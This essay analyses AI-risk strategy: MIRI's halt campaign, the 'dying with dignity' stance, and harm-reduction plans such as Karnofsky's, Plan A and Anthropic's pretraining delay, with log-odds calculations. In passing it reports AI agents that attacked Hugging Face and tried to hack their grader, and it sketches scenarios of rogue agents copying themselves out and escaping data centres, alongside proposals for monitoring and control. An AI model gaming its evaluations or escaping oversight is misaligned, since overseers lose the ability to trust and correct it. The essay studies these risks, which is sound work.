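Someone who accepted these figures could truthfully say both that a halt might save humanity and that humanity will almost certainly die. About five-sixths of humanity's chance of survival would come from the possibility of a halt. Raising the chance of a halt from 1% to 2% would raise the overall chance of survival to about 1.1%, a gain of nearly 0.9 bits. For the overall chance to reach 10%, the chance of a halt would have to be about 20%.

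The version of *The Problem* (2024) on MIRI's website calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. This conditional forecast leaves open how likely governments are to prevent them from doing so, so it can't be used to work out an overall probability of survival. Bensinger and Howe also thought that alignment might take several generations of researchers, and that the world was extremely unlikely to have that long.

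The founders have said little to suggest that their overall forecast has improved much. In December 2025, Yudkowsky still described the end of the world as approaching "along its default course". In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), Soares called the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques. A month later, he told an interviewer he thought there was a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left. That figure depends on both when superintelligence arrives and whether humanity survives it, so it doesn't show that he expects a near-even chance of survival.

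In the same interview, Soares compared his confidence to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen: he is sure he would lose but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. He also said that he didn't think extinction was inevitable and that he was doing everything he could to stop it. The two remarks are consistent if he is nearly certain about what superintelligence would do but less certain that anyone will build it.

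Soares then came close to connecting the campaign with the 2022 stance. C.S. Lewis, the British novelist and Christian writer, had argued in a 1948 essay that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, not cowering. Soares said instead, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Like Yudkowsky in 2022, he was describing how people should behave if they are going to fail, but the activity he chose might prevent the disaster. Gioino's article doesn't record him mentioning dignity or log-odds, and he may not have had Yudkowsky's post in mind.

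MIRI's 2024 update connects the stance to its change of course more directly. To explain the change, MIRI quoted Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that he saw no way out through hard work alone and that people could prepare for an unknown miracle. The quotation stops just before he says that such preparation probably looks like trying to die with more dignity. MIRI also warned against both giving up and piling up optimistic assumptions, and predicted that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction. The public's response to ChatGPT was unexpected, and MIRI reorganized to make use of it.

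The call for a halt is therefore best understood as an application of the 2022 stance, along with a modest change in forecast. MIRI came to think that governments were more likely to act than it had thought, and it stopped expecting technical research to succeed without their help. The slogan was less useful for this work because a treaty needs support from people who have never accepted that AI will probably kill them, whereas a researcher can try to die with dignity without persuading anyone else.

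It also needs people to at least take the forecast seriously. One critic, replying to MIRI's communications plan, put the chance of doom below 20% and complained that MIRI made few predictions anyone could check before the catastrophe itself. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected a small group to write the first superhuman AI and had dismissed the neural networks that now dominate the field. A defender compared MIRI to climate scientists, who can predict the climate of 2100 without predicting the weather two months ahead. The first critic's side made the good point that climate scientists also make nearer-term predictions, such as for the climate of 2040.

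### The Stop AI blockade

Members of the protest group Stop AI took more confrontational action by blockading OpenAI. They put the chance of extinction above 99% and speak of acting "with dignity". Their forecast and vocabulary are close to Yudkowsky's, but his 2022 post doesn't clearly support or condemn the blockade.

A blockade could help prevent extinction only by changing what other people do, for example if news coverage led voters to ask for a ban or employees to reconsider their work. The blockade itself might delay one company for a few hours while its competitors carry on, and Yudkowsky argues that even a permanent halt at one company would not be enough. By his measure, the protesters would earn dignity for any resulting improvement in humanity's odds, but not for the sacrifice itself.

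A protest would probably change humanity's odds of survival only slightly, and it could raise or lower them. If the chance of survival is 1%, raising it by one part in a hundred, to 1.01%, would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, and lowering it by the same amount would lose as many. Being nearly certain of extinction doesn't help protesters work out whether they are raising the odds or lowering them.

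Yudkowsky's rules from 2022 exclude some kinds of protest. He opposed lies, public hysteria, and crimes people justify by a rescue that won't come. A calm blockade by people who say exactly what they believe is neither dishonest nor hysterical, and it does far less harm than the bank robbery he used as his example. But it breaks the law and obstructs people who haven't agreed to it. He didn't discuss civil disobedience, in which protesters openly break a minor law and accept the punishment. Someone who strongly dislikes breaking rules for a good cause could read his argument as ruling it out.

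MIRI's later statements leave some room for disagreement. In 2024 MIRI said it wasn't investing in protests or demonstrations because they didn't play to its strengths. It was glad that others were making progress with them, and some of its staff joined protests as individuals. MIRI thus approved of protest in general, but it didn't mention blockades.

The two kinds of campaign may also hinder each other. The LessWrong commenter who doubted the value of publicity in 2022 thought pessimists had to choose between starting a social revolt and working with officials, and hadn't seen many recent revolts succeed in rich countries. MIRI depends on meetings with legislators, who might become less willing to listen if they associate its views with people blocking doors. A reader of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article argued the opposite, that extreme demands can draw attention to a cause and increase support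 for its moderate members. If so, the blockade could help MIRI even if most people disliked the protest.

Soares's experience with Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests how hard such effects are to predict. A day or two before Coxon resigned in September 2026, Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead. Coxon quit anyway and wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning brought the issue to a much wider audience, and Soares later told his interviewer that he was "super glad" Coxon had ignored his advice.

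## How the stance differs from a harm-reduction plan

Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop. Many others who take the danger seriously would rather make continued development safer. Their most direct reply to Yudkowsky came from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

### Karnofsky's case for muddling through

Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even in a future with what he called minimal dignity. In that future, the groups working on the danger stop growing in size and influence, and none has a highly surprising research insight. The figure doesn't cover the other risks he saw in AI. He didn't want anyone to relax, since he thought humanity was on a part of the logistic success curve where extra effort makes a real difference.

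He first argued that people who were nearly certain of a takeover bore the burden of proof, since a takeover is a fairly specific event. Pessimists argue that survival is the specific event, because a superintelligence could have a vast range of aims and few of them would leave room for people. This dispute doesn't settle much, because either side can describe the outcome it doubts as the specific one.

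Karnofsky then sketched how things might go well, in two stages. In the first, developers build AI systems about as capable as people that don't try to seize power. He thought this might be easy or very hard. A system trained on a lot of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping I'll do", and a little further training might be enough to make it act on it. Developers could also train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, or search hard for situations in which a system misbehaves.

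In the second stage, less careful developers also build dangerous systems, but trustworthy systems greatly outnumber them. People could use the trustworthy systems to find a cheap method of alignment that also works on more capable AI, or to repair security holes faster than attackers find them. They might also demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict monitoring.

He found three objections plausible but thought each was less than 50% likely. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has a trustworthy system to help. Reaching human-level ability might also give AI ambitious, unwanted aims. A few hostile systems might win even when outnumbered, if attacking is easier than defending.

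A rough calculation shows how these estimates relate to his 10%. Suppose each of the three objections independently has a 50% chance of being true, and any one of them is enough to doom humanity. The chance that none is true is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance of survival would be higher if the objections tend to be true together or if humanity might survive even if one is true, and lower if there is a fourth problem he didn't consider. Yudkowsky's remark to Roose implies a survival chance of one in 200, which in the same calculation requires each objection to be about 83% likely. Two people whose estimates for each objection are 50% and 83% would therefore differ by a factor of about 25 on the chance of survival.

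Karnofsky also had an intuition that successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up. He mentioned the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear explosions, other than tests, since 1945. He expected society to handle AI badly, with weak standards and reckless people in even the best companies, and still thought it might get through. His examples show that messy efforts can succeed, but not how often, because he picked them for having succeeded. One reader of *Success without dignity* pointed to cases that went worse, such as social media and the food industry, where companies made few efforts to prevent harm. That reader thought technology was speeding up while society got no better at dealing with the harm it caused.

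### Waiting for a miracle or improving the odds

Karnofsky contrasted his own outlook with one in which humanity is doomed unless a miracle happens. On that view, hardly anything matters except allowing more time for a miracle and supporting unexpectedly brilliant people with unexpectedly great ideas. Karnofsky thought humanity could be doomed or fine whether its efforts go well or badly, so every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security helps. So does less glamorous work, such as explaining the problem clearly and keeping a good reputation with regulators.

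Karnofsky suspected that the pessimists' outlook was self-serving for people who disliked publicity and lobbying and would rather pursue revolutionary ideas. His suspicion fits Yudkowsky's 2021 wish for a secret research team better than it fits MIRI's later campaign for a halt, which depends on both publicity and lobbying.

In a companion essay, Karnofsky preferred the word "playbook" to "plan". People need a plan when failure is the default and several particular things have to go right. A playbook is a set of moves that can each help even if people neglect the others. His four moves were alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a careful and successful AI company, and better information security. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

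Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree about how the parts of the problem affect one another. In Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind, a warning achieves nothing because nobody has a remedy. Karnofsky thought one convincing warning could strengthen the case for standards, which might slow every company down and give researchers time to find a remedy. If he is right, a person can improve the odds without waiting for everyone else to succeed.

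### How his premises have held up

In 2023 Karnofsky took some comfort that developers trained their best models with a great deal of text prediction and "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", a method in which a system tries things and receives a reward for good results. He worried most about rewarding a system for the outcome of a long task without checking the many steps it took. He noted that the most capable systems had not received much of this training, but guessed that they would get more.

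In 2024 developers began successfully using reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models to reason, and Greenblatt (2025) mentioned "large scale-ups in RL" in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The simplest and safest-looking path that Karnofsky described is no longer available. Since he expected the situation to get worse, his 10% figure may already have allowed for some of this.

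His hopes also depended on supervisors giving accurate rewards, so that a system couldn't do better by deceiving or overpowering them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described such a failure in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents count against the idea that making human-level systems trustworthy will take almost no effort, though they don't prove that it can't be done.

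The objection about speed also looks stronger. Karnofsky had relied heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose schemes Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2022. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) recounts a scenario in which a swarm of rogue agents gains control of the company that made it, copies itself out, and spreads through the internet. Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain. He has moved toward the pessimists on what to do, but he considers a takeover within a year plausible, which is still far short of nearly certain.

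Other developments favor Karnofsky, because people have made more than the minimal effort he assumed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a California law, SB 53, requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of sequence, in which companies adopt loose standards voluntarily and governments later make them official.

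### Two plans for short deadlines

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, asked what to do if AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. He imagined a company that believed this would happen and was willing to follow his plan, but wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. He also assumed that nobody would stop racing and that researchers would make no major breakthrough in alignment.

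At a minimum, Hobbhahn wanted the first AI that significantly speeds up alignment research not to be secretly working against its makers, and he wanted nobody to be able to steal it. He thought developers should keep models reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect the real reasons for their actions. They should monitor that reasoning and also restrict each system as if it might be hostile. He compared these measures to at least adding brakes to a car before anyone has thought about airbags or seatbelts.

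One commenter complained of an unwarranted "doom mentality", because Hobbhahn had said that leaving out any of the basic measures would very likely be catastrophic. Hobbhahn conceded the point and explained that he meant the risk would exceed what he thought humanity should accept, a level far below near-certain catastrophe. Another commenter thought that leaving out governments was a reasonable assumption but excluded a lot of useful work, since ChatGPT had already drawn the US government in more than many people expected.

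Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimated that superintelligence would arrive perhaps in early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. He thinks that unless the leading company solves alignment during a period of extremely fast progress, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive "pacing" (a deliberate slowdown) within the next 6 to 12 months.

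He recommended that people without technical skills try to persuade companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or press California for a law or executive order. If an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurred in the next six months, they could also lobby Congress and the president. He thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were working on things unlikely to help in time. Technical people could measure how far companies have automated their research and how they use their computing power, which would make a pause easier to carry out. He still wanted some people working on alignment in case superintelligence arrived soon anyway.

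Jurkovic gives advice similar to MIRI's, but his forecast is less pessimistic. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him comparing the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 to a coin toss, if there is no substantial slowdown. A person can therefore want a pause without expecting almost certain failure. A pause that gained one bit, doubling the odds of survival, would also raise the probability of survival far more at his odds than at Yudkowsky's.

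### The same bits, very different gains

Suppose someone proposes a harm-reduction plan that they think would raise humanity's chance of survival from 70% to 80%. The odds would rise from 7:3 to 4:1, a factor of about 1.71. A pessimist who starts at 0.1% and accepts that the plan would multiply the odds by the same factor would expect the chance of survival to rise to about 0.17%. In both cases, the gain in log odds is about 0.78 bits.

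| | Plan's author | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without the plan | 70% | 0.1% |
| Survival with the plan | 80% | 0.17% |
| Gain in bits | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 0.07 |
| Expected lives, of 8 billion | 800 million | 5.7 million |

A follower of Yudkowsky's stance and a harm-reduction planner should both be glad if somebody carries out a plan that raises the log-odds of survival, as long as it has no other downside. Aiming to raise those odds therefore doesn't distinguish his stance from harm reduction.

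The plan's author and the pessimist start to disagree when they have to choose between projects. Suppose the people working on the plan could instead run a campaign that raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and everyone agrees that a halt would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. The author expects the campaign to add 0.2 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and the plan to add 10. The pessimist expects the campaign to add 0.9 points and the plan to add 0.07. The author would therefore choose the plan, expecting 50 times the benefit, and the pessimist would choose the campaign, expecting about 13 times the benefit.

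With these figures, anyone who puts the chance of survival above about 1.3% should prefer the plan. If the campaign could raise the chance of a halt by ten percentage points, that threshold would rise to about 14%. The choice depends on both how easily people can change politics and how dangerous AI is, so someone far more hopeful than Yudkowsky might still favor the campaign.

A pessimist also has good reason to deny that the plan is worth 0.78 bits. Suppose humanity can survive only if alignment is fairly easy. The author is sure it is, while the pessimist puts the chance at one in 700. Both agree that if alignment is easy, the plan would raise the chance of survival from 70% to 80%. The pessimist's overall estimate of survival then rises only from 0.1% to about 0.114%, a gain of 0.19 bits, which is about a quarter of the author's figure.

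### What each side would do

The table compares how a near-certain pessimist and the author of a typical harm-reduction plan would probably judge five kinds of action.

| Action | Pessimist | Author of a harm-reduction plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work inside a company | Helps a little, but may speed up development and leaves competitors untouched | Essential, because better training, monitoring and security each lower the risk |
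| Modest regulation | Too weak alone, but valuable if it makes a halt easier later | Valuable even if companies can evade parts of it |
| A halt | The best hope, though an unlikely one | Opinions range from undesirable to urgent |
| Public candor | Necessary, even if it costs access to powerful people | Usually good, but sometimes worth trading against influence |
| Long-shot research | One of the better uses of talent, if failure does no harm | Worth funding alongside more ordinary work |

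Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree less about safety work than the first row suggests. Yudkowsky praised interpretability research and would have settled for five trusted people at Anthropic, but he doubted that such work could save humanity while several companies were racing. Karnofsky called helping an AI company the trickiest and riskiest item in his playbook, because a company can always find a reason to put speed first this year and do good later.

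The two sides could work together on regulation for some time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest starting with domestic rules and expanding them into an international agreement. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models available to learn from or steal would be less capable. A pessimist can support domestic rules as a first step, while someone with a harm-reduction plan can support them for their own sake.

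Time is a larger obstacle. California bills usually take effect the following January, so Moses thinks a law on Jurkovic's schedule would need a two-thirds vote or some other special route. The state has also created a mandatory registry of AI auditors, but it starts in 2029, later than Jurkovic expects superintelligence. An author who thinks there are ten years left can reasonably count that registry as progress, but one who expects a crisis next year can't.

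People also differ about which mistake they fear more. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too little is far more dangerous than stopping it too much. She thinks badly designed rules would often just slow development by accident, which she considers a similarly small harm. She also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous. Yudkowsky was more wary of public fear in 2021, so people who want development to stop don't all agree about how candid to be with the public.

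### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how differently people can judge the same safety measure. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

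In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The two descriptions are compatible because a company can give up much of its lead and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei was measuring how far the delay set Anthropic back in a close race, while Lifland was measuring how much time it gained for humanity.

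Even two or three days of delay could matter a lot. If each year of delay adds one bit, which is a generous assumption, two and a half days would add about 0.007 bits. That would save about 8 million expected lives by the estimate of someone who puts survival at 70%, and about 38,000 by the estimate of someone who puts it at 0.1%. Neither has any reason to oppose the delay itself, and Lifland, who wants a full pause, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. The delay would also earn some dignity by the measure in Yudkowsky's 2022 post, because the company slowed down without waiting for its own systems to cause a disaster.

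Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming period of fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day minimum Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

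In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the more drastic step of capping at 15% the share of computing power that companies spend on improving AI. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate a delay of one year and still consider it "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover, so they would use the year to arrange something more durable.

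Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He later decided, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), that 85 would have been more accurate, and repeated that the driver has to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the edge is close and nobody can see it, but slowing down may be enough if the driver can learn where the edge is while moving slowly. Amodei believes something like the second view. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones can.

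### If both sides made the same forecast

Even if both sides gave humanity the same chance of survival, they could still disagree, because they might expect different results from each kind of work. Suppose two people both put survival at 10%. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is so easy that humanity survives whatever anyone does, and that otherwise nothing researchers do can save it. The second thinks alignment is hard but steady work could make the difference. The first would see almost no value in safety research, while the second might devote a career to it.

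If they did, some of the differences in the table would remain. Karnofsky disliked tactics that damage honest discussion among people working on AI risk. He thought such damage was usually a strong argument against a tactic, but reluctantly accepted that it wasn't always decisive. Yudkowsky treats honesty much more like a fixed rule, partly because he distrusts anyone's judgment about when to make an exception. Better estimates of AI risk would not remove that disagreement.

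The two sides might also accept different levels of risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against a pause, citing AI's great benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would lose as many lives as a 0.75-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. A one-year delay that reduced the risk by more than that would save more lives than it lost. Since Amodei thinks a year or two could reduce the risk greatly, his case against a pause has to depend mainly on whether one is possible and what other countries would do.

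Advocates of harm reduction are divided on that question. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. He would thus try a halt first and fall back on harm reduction, which would be a reasonable compromise between two people who agreed about the risk but not about politics.

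### Tractable alignment and political will

Each side accuses the other of relying on the kind of convenient assumption that Yudkowsky warned against. Pessimists say that harm-reduction plans work only if researchers can solve alignment in the time available with roughly their present methods. Amodei wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's objection is more specific. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

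Supporters of harm reduction reply that a halt works only if governments are willing to impose one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible", and Hobbhahn planned for a world where nobody would stop racing. Events so far partly support them. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. The 1,386 employees asked for tools to slow AI down but did not ask anyone to start using them.

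The accusation is fair only when someone treats the assumption as settled. Karnofsky thought aligning the first human-level systems might be easy, but said it might not be. MIRI described its policy work as very unlikely to save humanity. Both were betting on an uncertain possibility because they thought the alternatives were worse, which Yudkowsky's rules allow. Amodei's claim is harder to defend because "very small" is a confident conclusion about a problem nobody has solved. He does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

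The same event can also weaken one assumption and strengthen the other, as the Hugging Face attack did when it made Amodei more willing to slow down. Anyone who revised only one of the two estimates afterward was probably trying to avoid changing their plan.

Critch's point that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling applies here too. When the head of a leading AI company calls a pause infeasible, he makes it a little less feasible, because his competitors have less reason to expect him to join one. Many AI industry employees wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

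## Whether the stance also normalizes catastrophe

Pessimists reject harm-reduction plans mostly because they expect them to fail. The objection that a plan normalizes catastrophe would apply even if the plan worked, and it may also apply to Yudkowsky's own stance.

### The argument

The objection has three premises:

1. When informed people publish a plan and admit that it leaves a high risk of catastrophe, others conclude that the risk must be tolerable.
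2. Decision-makers who reach this conclusion accept dangers they would otherwise have refused.
3. The extra danger they accept can outweigh the safety that the plan's measures provide.

If all three are true, a plan can do harm overall even though each of its measures helps.

Whether the third premise is true depends heavily on the forecast. In the earlier example, the planner estimates that the plan would raise the chance of survival without a halt from 70% to 80%, while the pessimist estimates a rise from 0.1% to 0.17%. Suppose both also see a 1% chance of a halt, which would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. The planner should publish even if doing so destroys any chance of a halt, because the overall chance of survival would still rise from about 70% to 80%. For the pessimist, publishing does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a halt from 1% to less than about 0.92%.

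A political effect this small could just as easily be favorable. If publishing the plan raised the chance of a halt to 1.08%, the pessimist should value the plan about twice as much. The objection is therefore serious for people who already expect near-certain failure, but it gives the planner little reason to keep quiet. Even those pessimists need evidence about whether a plan moves opinion toward a halt or against it.

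### Reactions to Plan A

Plan A, the July 2026 proposal for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, is a good test because Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it with his team, has estimated the risk it would leave. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan. He compared this to “playing Russian roulette with everyone” (one bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7% chance of death). He still thought every alternative was worse. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, is subtitled “The least bad plan we currently know of”.

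Pessimists mainly doubted that it would work. Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. Soares expected people who used AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he hoped the attempt would make catastrophe less acceptable to world leaders, because he thought it might produce evidence that persuaded them to switch to “Plan S”, a complete shutdown of AI development.

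A commenter on the LessWrong version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* put the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if research continues much as it has, and thought that regulating research without stopping it would barely lower the risk. A co-author replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. MIRI (2025) had already rejected an even stricter arrangement, in which one international project develops advanced AI and all others are banned. It thought everyone dying was by far the most likely result.

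Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the plan could make matters worse by letting computing power build up. Governments would hold back software from about 2030 while computing power grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could race ahead with about 10,000 times as much computing power, even if nobody had become more tolerant of risk.

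Another LessWrong commenter came closest to the normalization objection with a story about how Plan A might decay. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training technique, and others copy it. The world doesn't end, so governments let the matter pass. Later, a test suggests that the technique may be making AI systems more inclined to scheme. By then the American president is busy with other disputes, and governments have already decided once that a worsening score wasn't worth a fight. Officials in this story get used to danger by making a series of exceptions, and the 15% figure plays no part.

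MIRI expressed a related worry in 2024, when it warned that ordinary politics would turn laws meant to keep humanity alive into ineffective compromises. One reader of Plan A objected to normalizing a permanent underclass in the plan's imagined future, rather than to normalizing catastrophe. None of these people set out the three premises above, so the argument is a reconstruction of what a pessimist could say. Others may have put it more directly.

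### Whether Plan A makes the risk look acceptable

The first premise seems weak in this case. Mowshowitz expected most people never to read the plan and to discuss five ideas instead: slowing AI down, making a deal with China, monitoring computing power, threatening to destroy it if the deal failed, and how fast everything would still happen. The 15% risk wasn't among them. A journalist at the news site Axios summarized the plan as a prescription to “slow everything down”. Someone who heard only that would probably conclude that the danger was serious. People who took false comfort from the plan may have got it from the happy ending, which one reader welcomed as “a positive path”.

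Plan A also doesn't treat 15% as an acceptable level of risk. Governments can continue the pause indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. The 15% is an estimate of the chance that the plan fails anyway. Kokotajlo worried most that regulators would approve a dangerous system because they wrongly thought it was safe, and next most that the agreement would break down.

The plan leaves governments to decide what is too dangerous. If one country allowed an alarming project, others could object, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the project's data centers. Kokotajlo described a case where an American company claims to have a safe route to superintelligence and other countries are only partly convinced. They might decide that things will probably be fine and that destroying the data centers isn't worth it. He admitted they could be wrong. The plan's safety therefore depends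 on governments staying afraid of moderate risks, and anything that reduced that fear would make catastrophe more likely.

There is some reason to think that standards slip, as the second premise requires. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more willing to pause if enough of them appeared. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honor the agreement, because people had already crossed many supposed red lines with almost no thought.

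Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises about the arrival of advanced AI. In one, AI systems at several companies told everyone that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause. The players running the companies refused, arguing that they had to accept the risk because their rivals would. In other games, leaders who had let the situation get out of hand suddenly reversed course, often after an incident such as an AI escaping from its data center, though usually too late. People who already expect a dangerous race designed these games. The results suggest that competition makes leaders accept more risk and accidents make them accept less, but they don't show what effect a published plan has.

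### Fatalism

The managers in Yudkowsky's DeepMind story carry on partly because they think nobody can do anything if the gloomy prophecies are true. He presented this as bad reasoning, but he opened the post by calling survival “unattainable”, which is what the managers need to believe.

A bleak forecast makes each harmful decision look smaller. If humanity otherwise has an 80% chance of survival, a harmful decision can reduce it by up to 80 percentage points. If the chance is only 0.5%, the decision can reduce it by at most half a point. That is still 40 million expected lives, but the manager making the decision may round it down to zero, as Yudkowsky did in his joke about doubling humanity's chances.

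Yudkowsky can reply that he told people to keep fighting, and that reducing even a small chance of survival is undignified. A better reply is to make the forecast conditional on someone building superhuman AI. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a manager a much stronger reason not to build it than the 2022 prediction that humanity will fail whatever happens.

A manager who expects a competitor to build the system anyway can accept even the conditional forecast and still go ahead. Yudkowsky expected Facebook to build it if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped. To avoid fatalism, he needs to ask for rules that would bind every company, as he has since 2023.

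Expecting almost certain failure doesn't force anyone to be passive. The LessWrong commenter who gave a 98% chance of disaster wanted governments to dissolve the AI laboratories and outlaw funding or training AI researchers. Until that was possible, the commenter favored any delay that might allow time for a miracle, which they guessed might be something like space aliens rescuing humanity.

### A lowered baseline

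Almost any other risk looks good compared with near-certain death. The table compares a plan that leaves a 15% chance of extinction with what would happen without it, counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Chance of extinction without the plan | Effect of the plan on expected survivors |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 6.8 billion more |
| 50% | 2.8 billion more |
| 15% | No change |
| 5% | 800 million fewer |

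Plan A looks like a great improvement to a pessimist and a disaster to someone who starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe. Kokotajlo, who thinks that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, repeatedly defended the plan by comparing it with the default. Even Soares, who doubted it would work, said that attempting it “doesn't look completely fatal”, which is favorable only by the standards of someone who expects everyone to die.

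Comparing a risk with a worse one doesn't mean approving of it. A surgeon can recommend an operation that kills 15% of patients if the disease kills nearly everyone who has it, and still want a safer operation. Yudkowsky never called a 50% chance of extinction acceptable, and he refused to stop regretting humanity's death.

But a surgical patient can refuse the operation, while most people whom superintelligence might kill have no say in whether anyone builds it. The developers are also creating the danger that their plan is supposed to reduce. If they compare the plan only with an uncontrolled race, they leave out the option of not building superintelligence. A pessimist who praises the plan for being better than near-certain death makes it easier for them to ignore that option.

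### Credit for ignored warnings

Yudkowsky wrote that it would be more dignified for humanity to die after its managers had been warned and had found “totally reasonable reasons” to go ahead anyway. A company could exploit this idea by employing a safety team, publishing the team's concerns, ignoring them, and presenting itself as more responsible than a company with no safety team.

The log-odds measure gives it no such credit. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and researchers develop a warning that has a 10% chance of persuading a company to stop. If the company stopped, humanity's chance would rise to 1%. Before the company decides, the overall chance is

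p = (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = 0.19%

The researchers have therefore contributed nearly one bit. If the managers go ahead, they lose that bit by returning the chance to 0.1%. They deserve blame for that, though the researchers still deserve credit for trying.

Yudkowsky's image of humanity's tombstone blurs this distinction, because the whole species gets a better epitaph for having been warned. He was consoling the people who give warnings, not excusing those who ignore them, and he was plainly being sarcastic when he called the managers' reasons reasonable. But a listener could easily miss that, especially one who works for the company.

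### Shared arithmetic

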